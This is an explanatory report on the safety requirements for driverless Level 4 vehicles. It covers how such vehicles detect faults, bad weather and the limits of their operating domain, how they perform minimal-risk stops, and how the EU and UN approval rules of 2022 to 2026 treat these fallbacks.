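# Safety requirements for driverless Level 4 vehicles: coping with disturbances, degradation and failures while driving

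## What changes when there is no driver to take over?

A Level 4 automated vehicle drives itself within set conditions and, when it cannot continue, stops safely without needing a person to take over. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, also covers passenger and goods vehicles that run between two fixed hubs, and cars that park themselves in a designated garage. The number 4 comes from J3016, a scale of driving automation maintained by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers.

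Most of the safety requirements specific to driverless Level 4 vehicles cover events that disrupt ordinary driving, such as a sensor failure, thickening fog, a road closed by police or a burst tyre. In a conventional car, the driver deals with all of these, usually without having prepared for that particular event. When there is no driver, engineers have to design a system that does whatever the driver would have done.

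### The driving task and its limits

ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent version of J3016, available as iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. Its central term, the dynamic driving task (DDT), covers all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time. The European Commission adds that operational functions, such as a steering correction, run over milliseconds, while tactical ones, such as choosing a lane, run over seconds. After a failure, a vehicle can usually delay a lane change for a few seconds, but it cannot delay steering.

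An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire DDT on a sustained basis. It does so within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. The Commission's list of conditions that the ADS must recognise includes rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, type of road and geographical area. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD and may set them narrowly, but the ADS must detect when it is about to cross one.

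Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the ADS from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. At Level 4 the ADS itself must respond by reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC), which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition. In the UN's 2026 rules the preferred term is "mitigated risk condition", as an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs shows. J3016 treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and an ADS that drives very well while all its parts work may still have no adequate way of stopping when one of them fails.

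The levels sort driving features by who does which job.

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver; the system either steers or controls speed | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Driver, who supervises while the system steers and controls speed | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | ADS, within its ODD | A "fallback-ready user", who must answer a request to take over |
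| 4, high automation | ADS, within its ODD | ADS |
| 5, full automation | ADS, with no ODD limits | ADS |

An automation level describes the roles that the design assigns to the driver and the system, regardless of what people actually do. A Level 2 driver who stops watching the road is negligent but is still the driver. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it intervenes only momentarily, but from Level 3 upwards avoiding crashes is part of the ADS's job. The older SAE wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* defines Level 5 as driving in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

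Level 3 and Level 4 features both perform the whole DDT. A Level 3 feature may also pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder. It remains at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee an MRC in every case within its ODD, so a person has to stay available.

### One camera failure at three levels

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, when the camera that reads the lane markings fails.

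At Level 2, both the system and the driver may notice a failure. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 assistance, requires the system to detect failures that affect its safe operation, including blocked or misaligned sensors. The system must then withdraw the affected assistance, gradually if that is safe, and tell the driver. If the failure affects the whole system, the system switches off and the driver goes on steering. The manufacturer must show that the failure stays controllable given how long a driver may take to react, but the regulation sets no number of seconds.

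Much therefore depends on the driver's attention. When everything is working, a driver can look away for five seconds, or 83 metres, before the system has to issue a warning. It must escalate the warning within three more seconds and begin to stop the vehicle itself no later than ten seconds after that. In the slowest permitted case, the vehicle travels for 18 seconds and 300 metres before the system begins to stop it.

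At Level 3, the ADS detects a failure and a person is supposed to take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. If the system detects a failure that stops it from meeting the rules, it must ask the driver to take over at once and escalate the request within four seconds. Meanwhile it keeps driving, perhaps more slowly. If nobody responds, it starts an MRM, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. At a steady 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the rate the system is meant not to exceed, takes another 4.2 seconds and 35 metres. A Level 3 vehicle whose camera fails may therefore have to cover about 200 metres without it, so its designers need to provide another way to find the lane. For a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential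 control unit, the system may start the MRM immediately, but the loss of a single sensor does not normally count as severe.

At Level 4 the ADS must both detect a fault and respond to it. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, it must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the entire DDT. If the other sensors cover what the camera saw, it may carry on. Otherwise it must perform an MRM, again aiming for no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe, and stop in the safest possible place. The ten-second wait no longer applies because there is no driver to take over. The rules give no figure in seconds for detecting the fault or starting the manoeuvre, but stopping in the lane at 4 m/s² still takes the same 4.2 seconds and 35 metres. Reaching a shoulder takes longer, and the vehicle must be able to sense its path until it stops.

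Some Level 4 vehicles have a driver's seat and may prompt the person in it to take over. J3016 allows this but does not require it, and lets designers rule it out where a sudden takeover would raise the risk of a crash. The vehicle's safety cannot depend on that person taking over.

### The driver as a general-purpose safety mechanism

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW and its partners argued the safety of a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams. It first explains what a driver makes possible at Levels 0 to 2, using a lane-keeping system as an example. If the system turned the wheel with full force, no driver could hold the car, even with both hands on the wheel. Engineers therefore limit the steering force or how quickly it can change. The limiter must be extremely reliable, but it is simple because it doesn't have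 to detect the lane or anyone in it. Within the limit, the car may still drift out of its lane, but gently enough for the driver to correct it.

This makes the rest of the system much easier to build. For the drifting that remains, Werling and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that one lane-keeping failure in every 1,000 hours might be acceptable, a rate that a manufacturer can demonstrate by test driving. At the same rate, a driverless fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each working ten hours a day, would have ten lane-keeping failures a day, with no driver to steer the vehicles back.

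From Level 3 upwards, they argue, it is no longer enough to cap steering and braking force and rely on an attentive driver to handle the rest. Limiting steering force does not help when the sensors miss a pedestrian. Limiting braking helps little, because a vehicle that must avoid a collision by itself sometimes needs to brake as hard as it can. Every component that helps recognise danger or respond to it has to meet demanding standards, both for faults and for performance when nothing is broken. Their evidence comes from a Level 3 system that runs at up to 60 km/h, but the argument is stronger at Level 4, where no driver can take over even after ten seconds.

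The driver's other great merit is being able to handle emergencies that nobody listed in advance. Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written in collaboration with the truck maker Scania, observed that car makers usually rely on the human driver to handle unanticipated failures once they occur. J3016 gives the example of a Level 3 car whose tyre bursts. The person in the driver's seat feels the car handling badly and takes over, whether or not any sensor has registered the burst.

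The Level 2 rules openly rely on a driver being there to take over. Under UNECE's Regulation 171, the system need only "aim to" detect the limits within which it works. A manufacturer may declare limits that the system cannot detect, if it can justify to the approval authority why this is safe. For driverless Level 4 vehicles, the European Commission requires the ADS to recognise the boundaries of its ODD and to anticipate leaving it, so a limit it cannot detect is a serious defect.

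None of this makes the human driver a very dependable part. Regulation 171 itself warns that the better a system works, the less closely its driver is likely to supervise it, and that monitoring equipment cannot directly tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. A driverless vehicle does away with that weakness. What its designers lose is breadth, and they have to recover it piece by piece:

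- Perception has to work out that it is seeing badly, which a driver peering through a dirty windscreen knows without trying.
- Planning has to find a way to stop that suits the road, the traffic and whatever equipment still works.
- The power supply needs a reserve. J3016 gives the case of a Level 4 vehicle that loses its main electrical supply and reaches an MRC on a backup source.
- Steering and brakes need enough capability left after a fault to finish the manoeuvre. In most ordinary cars a driver's arms and legs can still turn the wheels and press the brakes when the power assistance fails, and a driverless vehicle has no such reserve.

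### Why switching off is not enough

For many machines, the safe response to a fault is to cut the power. A bench saw soon becomes harmless when its motor stops. A Level 2 system can similarly switch off because there is a driver in the car to take over.

Doing the same to a driverless vehicle at 60 km/h would leave well over a tonne of metal rolling for several hundred metres on a flat road. On a bend, the vehicle could leave its lane much sooner. If a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, on a curve with a radius of 200 metres, and its steering fails so that it runs straight on, it crosses the edge of the lane after about 18 metres, or 1.1 seconds. Braking hard as well as cutting the power would shorten the distance, but it would not steer the car, and a lorry close behind might hit it.

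So some part of the vehicle has to keep working until the vehicle stops. J3016 describes a "failure mitigation strategy" even for a catastrophe that disables the ADS completely, in which the rest of the vehicle brings itself to a controlled stop along its path. This last resort is much cruder than a fallback by the ADS, but it still needs brakes and the electricity to work them.

### Where a stop counts as safe

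Stopping is not always safe, because a car stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle. J3016 accepts a stop in the current path of travel as one possible minimal risk condition (MRC), along with leaving the active lanes or returning to a depot, depending on the failure and the circumstances. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a sharp criticism of this latitude. According to that criticism, if an MRC is whatever stopped state a system can manage, then a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves one and so qualifies as Level 4, which removes the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4.

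The remedy proposed there is to separate the *attainable* condition, the best that this ADS can do now, from the *expected* one, the best that a fully working ADS could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no ADS could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane satisfies both conditions. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may also have to stop in its lane, but a working ADS could have reached the shoulder. Even if stopping is the right choice at that moment, the ADS has failed to do what Level 4 requires.

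One drawback of the proposal, which its author admits, is that someone has to decide where the ADS ends and the vehicle begins, and a brake actuator could belong to either. Still, the criticism seems right on the main point. We can't tell much about safety from the fact that a vehicle "reached a minimal risk condition" unless we also know where it stopped and whether a working system could have done better.

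### What Level 4 does not promise

Level 4 requires the ADS to deal with problems without a driver taking over, but it does not require the vehicle to complete difficult journeys. The vehicle may refuse a trip because the conditions for starting the ADS are not met, slow down in limp-home mode, or stop partway because it has begun to snow and snow is outside its ODD. It may also request advice or approval of a manoeuvre from remote staff, though under the EU rules they do not drive it. A service that does these things often will annoy its passengers, and perhaps other road users held up behind the vehicle, but it is still Level 4.

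### The five steps of a fallback

Arranged in order of time, the European Commission's requirements for a driverless vehicle in trouble come to five steps.

1. Detect. The ADS diagnoses faults in itself and malfunctions elsewhere in the vehicle, and notices when conditions no longer match its ODD or soon will not.
2. Decide. It judges whether it can still perform the whole DDT. A minor fault calls for a safe response, which may mean carrying on; a fault that prevents the DDT calls for an MRM.
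3. Act. It slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, allowing for traffic, for the road and for whatever braking and steering remain. J3016 lets it drive outside its ODD for a time while it does so, which it may well have to if the fog arrives before the next lay-by.
4. Remain safe. It warns its occupants and other road users, for example with hazard lights, and stays where it is.
5. Recover. It moves off only after its own checks, an operator on board or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

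## What can go wrong while the vehicle is driving itself?

A burst tyre, fog, a crashed computer or an unmapped road closure can trigger a fallback. Such causes fall into five classes.

| Class | Examples | Is anything in the vehicle broken? |
|---|---|---|
| External disturbance | Fog, ice, a closed road, dark traffic signals, another driver running a red light | No |
| Gradual internal degradation | Dirty or misaligned sensors, worn brakes, a low battery, a lost backup | Sometimes |
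| Sudden failure | A computer crash, a severed data cable, loss of the main power supply | Yes |
| Functional insufficiency | Sensors that confuse a stopped car with the background, a specification that omits potholes | No |
| Unspecified event | A combination of circumstances that the designers never imagined or dismissed as too unlikely | Not necessarily |

The class of a problem suggests a remedy. Fog lifts by itself, a dirty lens needs cleaning and a failed computer needs replacing. A functional insufficiency recurs in the same circumstances until engineers change the design. The vehicle may have no prepared response to an event that nobody specified.

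### Faults, errors and failures

In the European Commission's approval rules, a fault is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. Both definitions date from 2022, before *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules.

In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain that a fault puts part of the system into an incorrect state, called an error, which may lead to a failure. For example, a cracked solder joint in the sensor that measures the steering angle is a fault. If the sensor then reads two degrees when the wheels point straight ahead, the wrong value in the computer is the error. The failure occurs when the car steers out of its lane.

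A fault can also have no immediate effect. If a backup battery no longer holds its charge, the car drives as before until the main supply fails. Lost redundancy therefore counts as degradation even when the backup is completely dead, because the vehicle has lost its reserve but can still drive as well as before.

Random hardware faults, such as a chip burning out, usually affect one vehicle at a time. Systematic faults are mistakes in the design or the software, so every vehicle built to that design has them.

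### When nothing is broken

A functional insufficiency can be a performance limit. For example, engineers might require the ADS to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. As Werling and colleagues point out, no current perception system can do this every time, and intensive testing will always find cases where the system does not meet the requirement.

The specification can also have gaps. If it doesn't require the ADS to slow down for bad road surfaces, a car that hits a pothole at full speed still meets the specification.

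Törngren and colleagues note that performance limits are always present to some degree but show only in particular situations. Sometimes they show only when several circumstances combine. Werling and colleagues built an artificial data set about a stopped vehicle that partly blocks a lane. When the approaching car travelled at 8 metres per second, the angle of the stopped vehicle did not affect how far away a sensor detected it. At 17 metres per second, the angle had a large effect. Tests that started from the low speed and changed one factor at a time did not reveal this effect.

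The car industry has separate standards for faults (ISO 26262) and functional insufficiencies (ISO 21448), but the two are not always easy to separate. According to Werling and colleagues, many software faults come from a poor or incorrect specification rather than a programming mistake. The missing rule about potholes could count as either a fault or a functional insufficiency.

### Gradual and sudden loss

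Partial losses are harder to describe than complete ones. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled a synthetic Level 4 vehicle in which faults can affect sensing, computing, communication, power or actuation (the parts that move the steering and brakes). Each component has an availability between 0, for complete failure, and 1. For a sensor, the model multiplies this by what the sensor normally contributes to a task and by how well it works in the current conditions. The result is *q*, and the combined sensing capability is:

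1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ)

In an invented example, two sensors that contribute 0.8 each give a total of 0.96. If dirt halves the contribution of one, the total falls only to 0.88, so a second sensor can mask a slow decline in the first. If rain halves both, the total falls to 0.64. A fault and bad weather enter the formula in the same way and may leave the vehicle with the same capability, but only the fault needs repair in a workshop.

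A car may detect most things around it but have lost coverage to the rear left, where it needs to look before changing lanes. A good overall score can hide this gap, so Ferreira and Fallahi check each region around the vehicle separately.

Sudden failures leave less time to respond than gradual ones, but they are often easier to notice, as when a computer stops sending messages. By contrast, a sensor one degree out of alignment still delivers plausible measurements, but it places a car 100 metres ahead about 1.7 metres to one side of its true position, or half the width of a typical lane. Gradual degradation has no obvious point at which it becomes unacceptable, so someone has to choose a threshold. It may also end in sudden failure, as when a battery's voltage falls until the computers shut down.

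A broken data link inside the vehicle can leave the computer unable to control the brakes, even when both work. Losing the radio link to remote staff is less serious because, under the EU rules, the ADS does the driving, but a vehicle waiting for advice may be stuck.

### Nearly 30 reasons to stop

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list 27 reasons why a privately used automated car might perform an MRM, and sort them into three groups.

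| Group | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Driving failure within the ODD (17) | *The vehicle:* a crash involving it; a hardware or sensor fault; a software error; loss of internal power; violent or unexpected interference by occupants. *Communication:* a long loss of the radio link; an impermissible short one, including dead spots; failure of the traffic management system, including by cyber attack. *Surroundings:* local heavy rain, snow or extreme temperatures; floods or landslides; flash ice; fog banks; objects on the road; poor markings or a very dirty road; roadworks; other people's traffic violations; crashes and jams |
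| Reaching or exceeding ODD limits (4) | Going on would involve a traffic violation; the car leaves its ODD and no driver takes over; the sensors provide no reliable information; markings or signals are incorrect |
| Unexpected, not considered in the design (6) | Temporary outside instructions; a foreseeable hazard that designers overlooked; a known hazard more extreme than they assumed; situations beyond imagination or excluded as too improbable; changed conditions without a matching update; incorrect behaviour by occupants |

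In the first group, "failure" means that the car can no longer drive as intended, for whatever reason. More than half of the entries in that group are changes in the surroundings rather than faults in the car.

The European Commission uses three categories of scenario instead: nominal, critical and failure. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical situations within the ODD. Critical scenarios cover very unlikely conditions and operational insufficiencies, including those due to weather or human factors, that call for emergency operation. In failure scenarios, a component has failed, but the vehicle may still operate normally if it keeps its minimum level of safety. The UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) uses the same three categories in its *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

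The same event can therefore be classified differently. The Commission lists roadworks, crashes and traffic jams among the things an ADS should handle in nominal driving, whereas Kröger and Brettin list them as reasons to stop. Both can be right, because roadworks are routine until, for example, the temporary signs contradict each other.

Kröger and Brettin's third group has no full counterpart in the EU scheme. The Commission counts exceptionally improbable conditions as critical scenarios, but the ADS has to cope only with those that are "reasonably foreseeable", which excludes situations nobody could imagine.

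The list works well as a checklist for designers. It draws on outside sources and its authors' own experience, and is not presented as complete. Some entries overlap, such as the two about road markings and the two about occupants. The list also gives no frequencies, so designers cannot tell from it whether flash ice or a software error is the more pressing problem.

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers distinguish two reasons why they cannot predict an event. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent variation. For example, whether a pedestrian steps out in front of the car today is a matter of chance, and more data will not make it less likely. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that needs to know its wheel diameter to calculate its speed. Just after starting, the car has only a rough value for the diameter, which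 improves as it takes measurements.

Often both are present. Suppose a sensor meets 1,000 pedestrians in tests and misses none. Whether it will miss the next one is treated as chance, but the rate at which it misses pedestrians is a fact that the engineers do not know exactly. A rate of zero would be rash, so Werling and colleagues estimate it as:

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives 1 in 1,002. After 10,000 encounters without a miss, it would give 1 in 10,002. The engineers would then know more, but whether a miss occurs in the next encounter would still be a matter of chance.

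Werling and colleagues do not consider the distinction crucial for calculating risk, because probability theory can handle both. That is reasonable for pedestrians, whom everyone expects to meet, but it works less well for an event nobody has thought of, because nobody has counted it or given it a probability.

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, written at Bosch, Gansch and Adee (2023) call this deeper ignorance ontological uncertainty. They imagine astronomers who believe that a universe contains only two planets. More observations would improve their estimates of where the planets are, but the model would still be wrong if there were a third. The astronomers would find out only when a planet moved in a way the model could not explain.

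Other writers, including Kröger and Brettin, put such events under epistemic uncertainty, which is simpler and does no harm if one remembers how much they differ from known weaknesses. The ADS can allow for a known weakness, for example by slowing down when its perception software gives a blurred shape a low confidence score. But when the software meets a kind of object that was missing from its training data, it may give a wrong answer a high score, and then nothing prompts the ADS to slow down.

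This is why epistemic uncertainty matters most for unforeseen events. Designers can leave a margin for known variation, but they cannot calculate one for something absent from their model. Gansch and Adee argue that protective measures built into the vehicle can hardly cope with the extreme case, because they reflect only what the designers knew. They favour restricting the ODD in the first place, and monitoring vehicles in service so that engineers can correct the model after a surprise, although this means that some vehicle has to meet the surprise first.

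### Heavy rain as a test of the classes

A driverless car travelling at 60 km/h into a cloudburst runs into several kinds of trouble at once.

The vehicle can lose grip. On a wet road, a fast-moving tyre has too little time to squeeze out the water beneath it, so friction drops, according to the review *Rubber Friction* (2025). At very high speeds the tyre may ride up on the water, or hydroplane, leaving almost no friction. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that braking and steering draw on the same limited grip, so a car braking hard in a wet bend has less left for turning.

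Rain also degrades the vehicle's sensors. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, receives weaker echoes because raindrops scatter and absorb the light. Cameras lose contrast, while radar is generally less affected. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments with artificial rain and found that its effect on lidar varied. In one experiment, the number of laser points returned from the target fell steadily as rain increased to 50 millimetres an hour. In another, it fell and then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour, which the experimenters attributed to changes in the nozzles and the drops they produced. In a third, the echoes weakened but the number of points hardly changed.

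Rain can reduce both detection range and grip, and the two losses compound each other. As an illustration, suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h can detect an obstacle 60 metres away on a dry road but only 35 metres away in the rain, and that the friction coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The braking distance grows from about 18 metres to 28, so the spare distance shrinks from 42 metres to 7. The car covers 7 metres in 0.4 seconds, so it must start braking within that time of detecting the obstacle. With only one of the two losses, it would still have at least 17 metres to spare. Werling and colleagues warn that a risk estimate which treats rain and grip as unrelated may therefore be too low.

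The cloudburst may also exceed a limit of the ODD. The Commission's 2022 text mentions rain in three roles: as a reason to drive more slowly in nominal traffic, as a critical scenario when it is heavy, and as a condition that can define the ODD. Each way of reading the situation suggests a response:

- If it is ordinary bad weather, the car should slow down and leave more room.
- If the problem is grip, it should also slow before bends and avoid braking and steering hard at the same time.
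- If the problem is a functional insufficiency of the lidar, it should rely more on other sensors and drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can still observe.
- If the rain exceeds the ODD, the car should stop. The ODD standard ISO 34503, as summarised in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), requires an MRM or a handover to a person at the border, which leaves a driverless car with the MRM.

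Diagnostic software should also not mistake the weak echoes for a hardware fault, or the car may end up in a workshop where technicians find nothing to repair.

Slowing down is appropriate under all four interpretations, so the ADS can start slowing before it determines which one is correct. Responding to only part of the problem works less well. Yang and colleagues tested a controller in simulation that adjusted to both road grip and visibility, and found that the two adjustments complemented each other.

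It may be hard to tell whether rain has exceeded the ODD limit. Xia and colleagues report that rain equipment at the CARISSMA test site delivered an average of about 31 millimetres an hour when set to 50. If a purpose-built facility can be that far off, an ODD limit defined only in millimetres an hour seems unreliable. A limit based on how far the car can detect obstacles and how hard it can brake would be more directly relevant to safety, but the car would have to measure both.

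### When several things fail together

Redundancy works well against independent faults, where one part failing does not make another more likely to fail. A common cause defeats redundancy by affecting several parts at once.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit of independence with a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, giving estimated miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000.

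Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 happens in spray so dense that each sensor has an even chance of missing the pedestrian. In half of those encounters, at least two sensors would miss the pedestrian. That alone would produce 50 failures in 100,000 encounters, about 45 times the earlier estimate. This could easily have gone unnoticed in the original tests, because the spray would add on average only half a miss per sensor in 1,000 encounters.

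Ordinary conditions can be common causes, which affect more than one safeguard at once. Radar and lidar both sometimes have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so they may miss the same stopped car. Werling and colleagues also describe a car designed to brake to a halt if its steering control fails. Ice disturbs the steering and also lengthens the stop, so braking protects the car less when it is needed.

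Engineers can often separate hardware and software well enough to stop a fault in one part from spreading to another. For performance limits, Werling and colleagues say that using different types of sensor reduces the shared influences but doesn't remove them. Törngren and colleagues are similarly cautious about a vehicle with a main driving system and a simpler supervisor. They give neither system the job of detecting common-cause faults on the road, and rely instead on careful design beforehand.

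One such precaution is diversity, meaning the use of parts that work differently. Kröger and Brettin cite nuclear power stations, where adding identical emergency generators cannot make the chance of total failure extremely low, so operators need generators of different designs. However, Törngren and colleagues mention that aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on separately written versions of the same software, because the benefit of this diversity is hard to quantify.

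Common causes can also affect a whole fleet. If 1,000 driverless cars each stopped once in 1,000 hours for independent reasons and stayed put for half an hour, one car would stop every hour on average, and ten would almost never be stopped at once. But if they all ran software that cannot handle dark traffic signals, a power cut could stop every car in the affected area within minutes. Together they could block the roads, even if stopping was a sensible response for each car. Kröger and Brettin note that the shoulder may not have enough room for several vehicles.

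A deliberate attack can produce the same pattern. Kröger and Brettin include cyber attacks among the reasons for an MRM, and the Commission requires manufacturers to protect the ADS against unauthorised access. An attack may disable parts that would normally fail independently, or affect many vehicles at a time the attacker chooses. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

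## What does the law require when the vehicle cannot carry on?

When a fault, fog or a closed road prevents a driverless vehicle from continuing, most of the rules written so far require it to stop in the safest place it can reach. They differ on who checks beforehand that the vehicle can do this and whether anyone must tell the authorities afterwards where it stopped.

### The European rules, clause by clause

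Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 regulation sets out the performance requirements. Point 3 covers the edge of the ODD, point 4 covers failures and point 5 covers stopping the vehicle. Neighbouring points cover crashes and passengers who want to get out.

| Situation | What the ADS must do |
|---|---|
| An ODD condition no longer holds, or soon will not | Detect or anticipate this, and respond |
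| The vehicle reaches the ODD boundary | Perform an MRM and warn the operator, if there is one |
| A fault does not significantly compromise performance | Respond safely |
| A failure in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle prevents the DDT | Perform an MRM |
| A major failure of any kind occurs | Signal it at once to occupants or operator, and to other road users |
| A failure affects braking or steering | Adapt the MRM to the performance that remains |
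| The vehicle is in a crash | Aim to stop and perform an MRM; resume only after checks |
| A passenger wants to stop | Provide a means of requesting an MRM |

The vehicle must stop at the boundary of its ODD. If fog passes the declared limit, for example, it must stop even if every part works and it could probably continue slowly. The duty to anticipate the boundary makes this rule less harsh, because the vehicle may have time to find a lay-by. At 60 km/h, two minutes' warning gives it 2 kilometres to do so, while five seconds' warning gives it only 83 metres. The regulation sets no minimum warning time. A map gives plenty of notice of a geographical boundary, but notice of bad weather depends on forecasts, sensors and how cautiously the manufacturer has set the limit.

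One clause on failures covers faults that do not significantly compromise performance, and another covers failures that prevent the DDT, which leaves a gap between them. Suppose the sensors on a vehicle's left side lose half their range. The vehicle's performance has clearly suffered, but it might still complete the route at 30 km/h, so neither clause fits. Elsewhere the regulation mentions temporary restrictions, such as a lower top speed, as part of a manufacturer's control strategy, so it presumably permits driving on slowly. The manufacturer has to justify the reduced speed and how long the vehicle may drive at it.

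The 4.0 m/s² that the ADS aims not to exceed during an MRM is roughly half of what a car can achieve in an emergency stop on a dry road. Braking at that rate from 50 km/h stops the car in 3.5 seconds and 24 metres, which leaves following drivers some time to react. The regulation permits harder braking for "severe" failures but does not define them. Leaving the ODD is not a failure, so fog alone does not permit harder braking. If a pedestrian steps out during the manoeuvre, a separate duty to avoid collisions applies, which may require an emergency stop.

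For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, such as shuttle buses, the same annex caps horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s² where traffic law sets no rule, though it accepts that an emergency may justify more. At that limit, a bus needs 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 24. For a bus that has lost a sensor, designers have to weigh the risk that a passenger falls against 16 more metres of driving with impaired sensing.

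The vehicle may leave the MRC, even without an operator, once the ADS's own checks confirm that the cause has gone. The system that initiated the stop may therefore also clear the vehicle to drive on. Another provision lets an operator request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever performance remains. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, because a vehicle that needs to crawl off the carriageway usually still has the fault that stopped it.

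### Separate rules for valet parking

Since 2022 the EU has approved driverless vehicles through a small-series scheme, which exempts them from some other approval rules but limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the European Commission decided that automated valet parking was ready for larger numbers, and added technical requirements that let manufacturers get approval for it without that limit. Driverless taxis, shuttles and hub-to-hub lorries are still subject to the limit and must still keep to a predefined area or route.

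The amendment also widens the definition of valet parking, which originally covered only cars that a person could drive too, and only in predefined parking facilities. The definition now covers any vehicle with an automated parking feature, within whatever ODD the manufacturer declares.

In return, the requirements are stricter. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower maximum where the site requires one. The vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in or entering its path, whereas the general rules require an ADS to avoid "reasonably foreseeable" collisions.

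Three new provisions cover fallback. The vehicle must go directly to an MRC if it detects misuse or damage to itself. It need not do so if it appears to have left its ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside. A driver may end the MRC by switching to manual mode and driving away.

The provision on positioning errors is sensible, since a car that treated every error as an exit from its ODD would keep blocking the ramps. Annex II contains nothing similar for vehicles on public roads, where positioning errors also happen. An unnecessary stop has milder consequences in a garage, however, because the traffic behind is slow and a car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in about 9 metres.

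### A UN framework that is not yet in force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, demonstrate that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance after deployment.

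Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, and it will enter into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The GTR, by contrast, creates no duty for a manufacturer until a country writes it into law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party is expected to start incorporating some or all of a new GTR into its national rules. A party that finds it cannot do so must tell WP.29 why.

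Both texts set few pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The rules distinguish features designed around a fallback user (ADSF-1) from features that need none (ADSF-2), which include those of driverless vehicles. An early version of the accompanying guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard when they stop. SAE International objected. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that SAE's correction made clear that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving the ODD. In May 2026 the drafters added a deceleration of 4 m/s² to an annex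 to the GTR, next to the words "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

"Mitigated" is arguably more accurate than "minimal", because a car standing in a fast lane has not reached the lowest possible risk. It may still be less dangerous than one that drives on without working sensors. The EU's *minimal* risk condition does not have to be the lowest possible risk either, so the change of word may make little practical difference. The change also does not address the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's objection that almost any stop can qualify.

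### Which stops are acceptable?

The UN requirements specify when a vehicle must fall back to an MRC, but not how it gets there or what the end state should be. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what the system can do.

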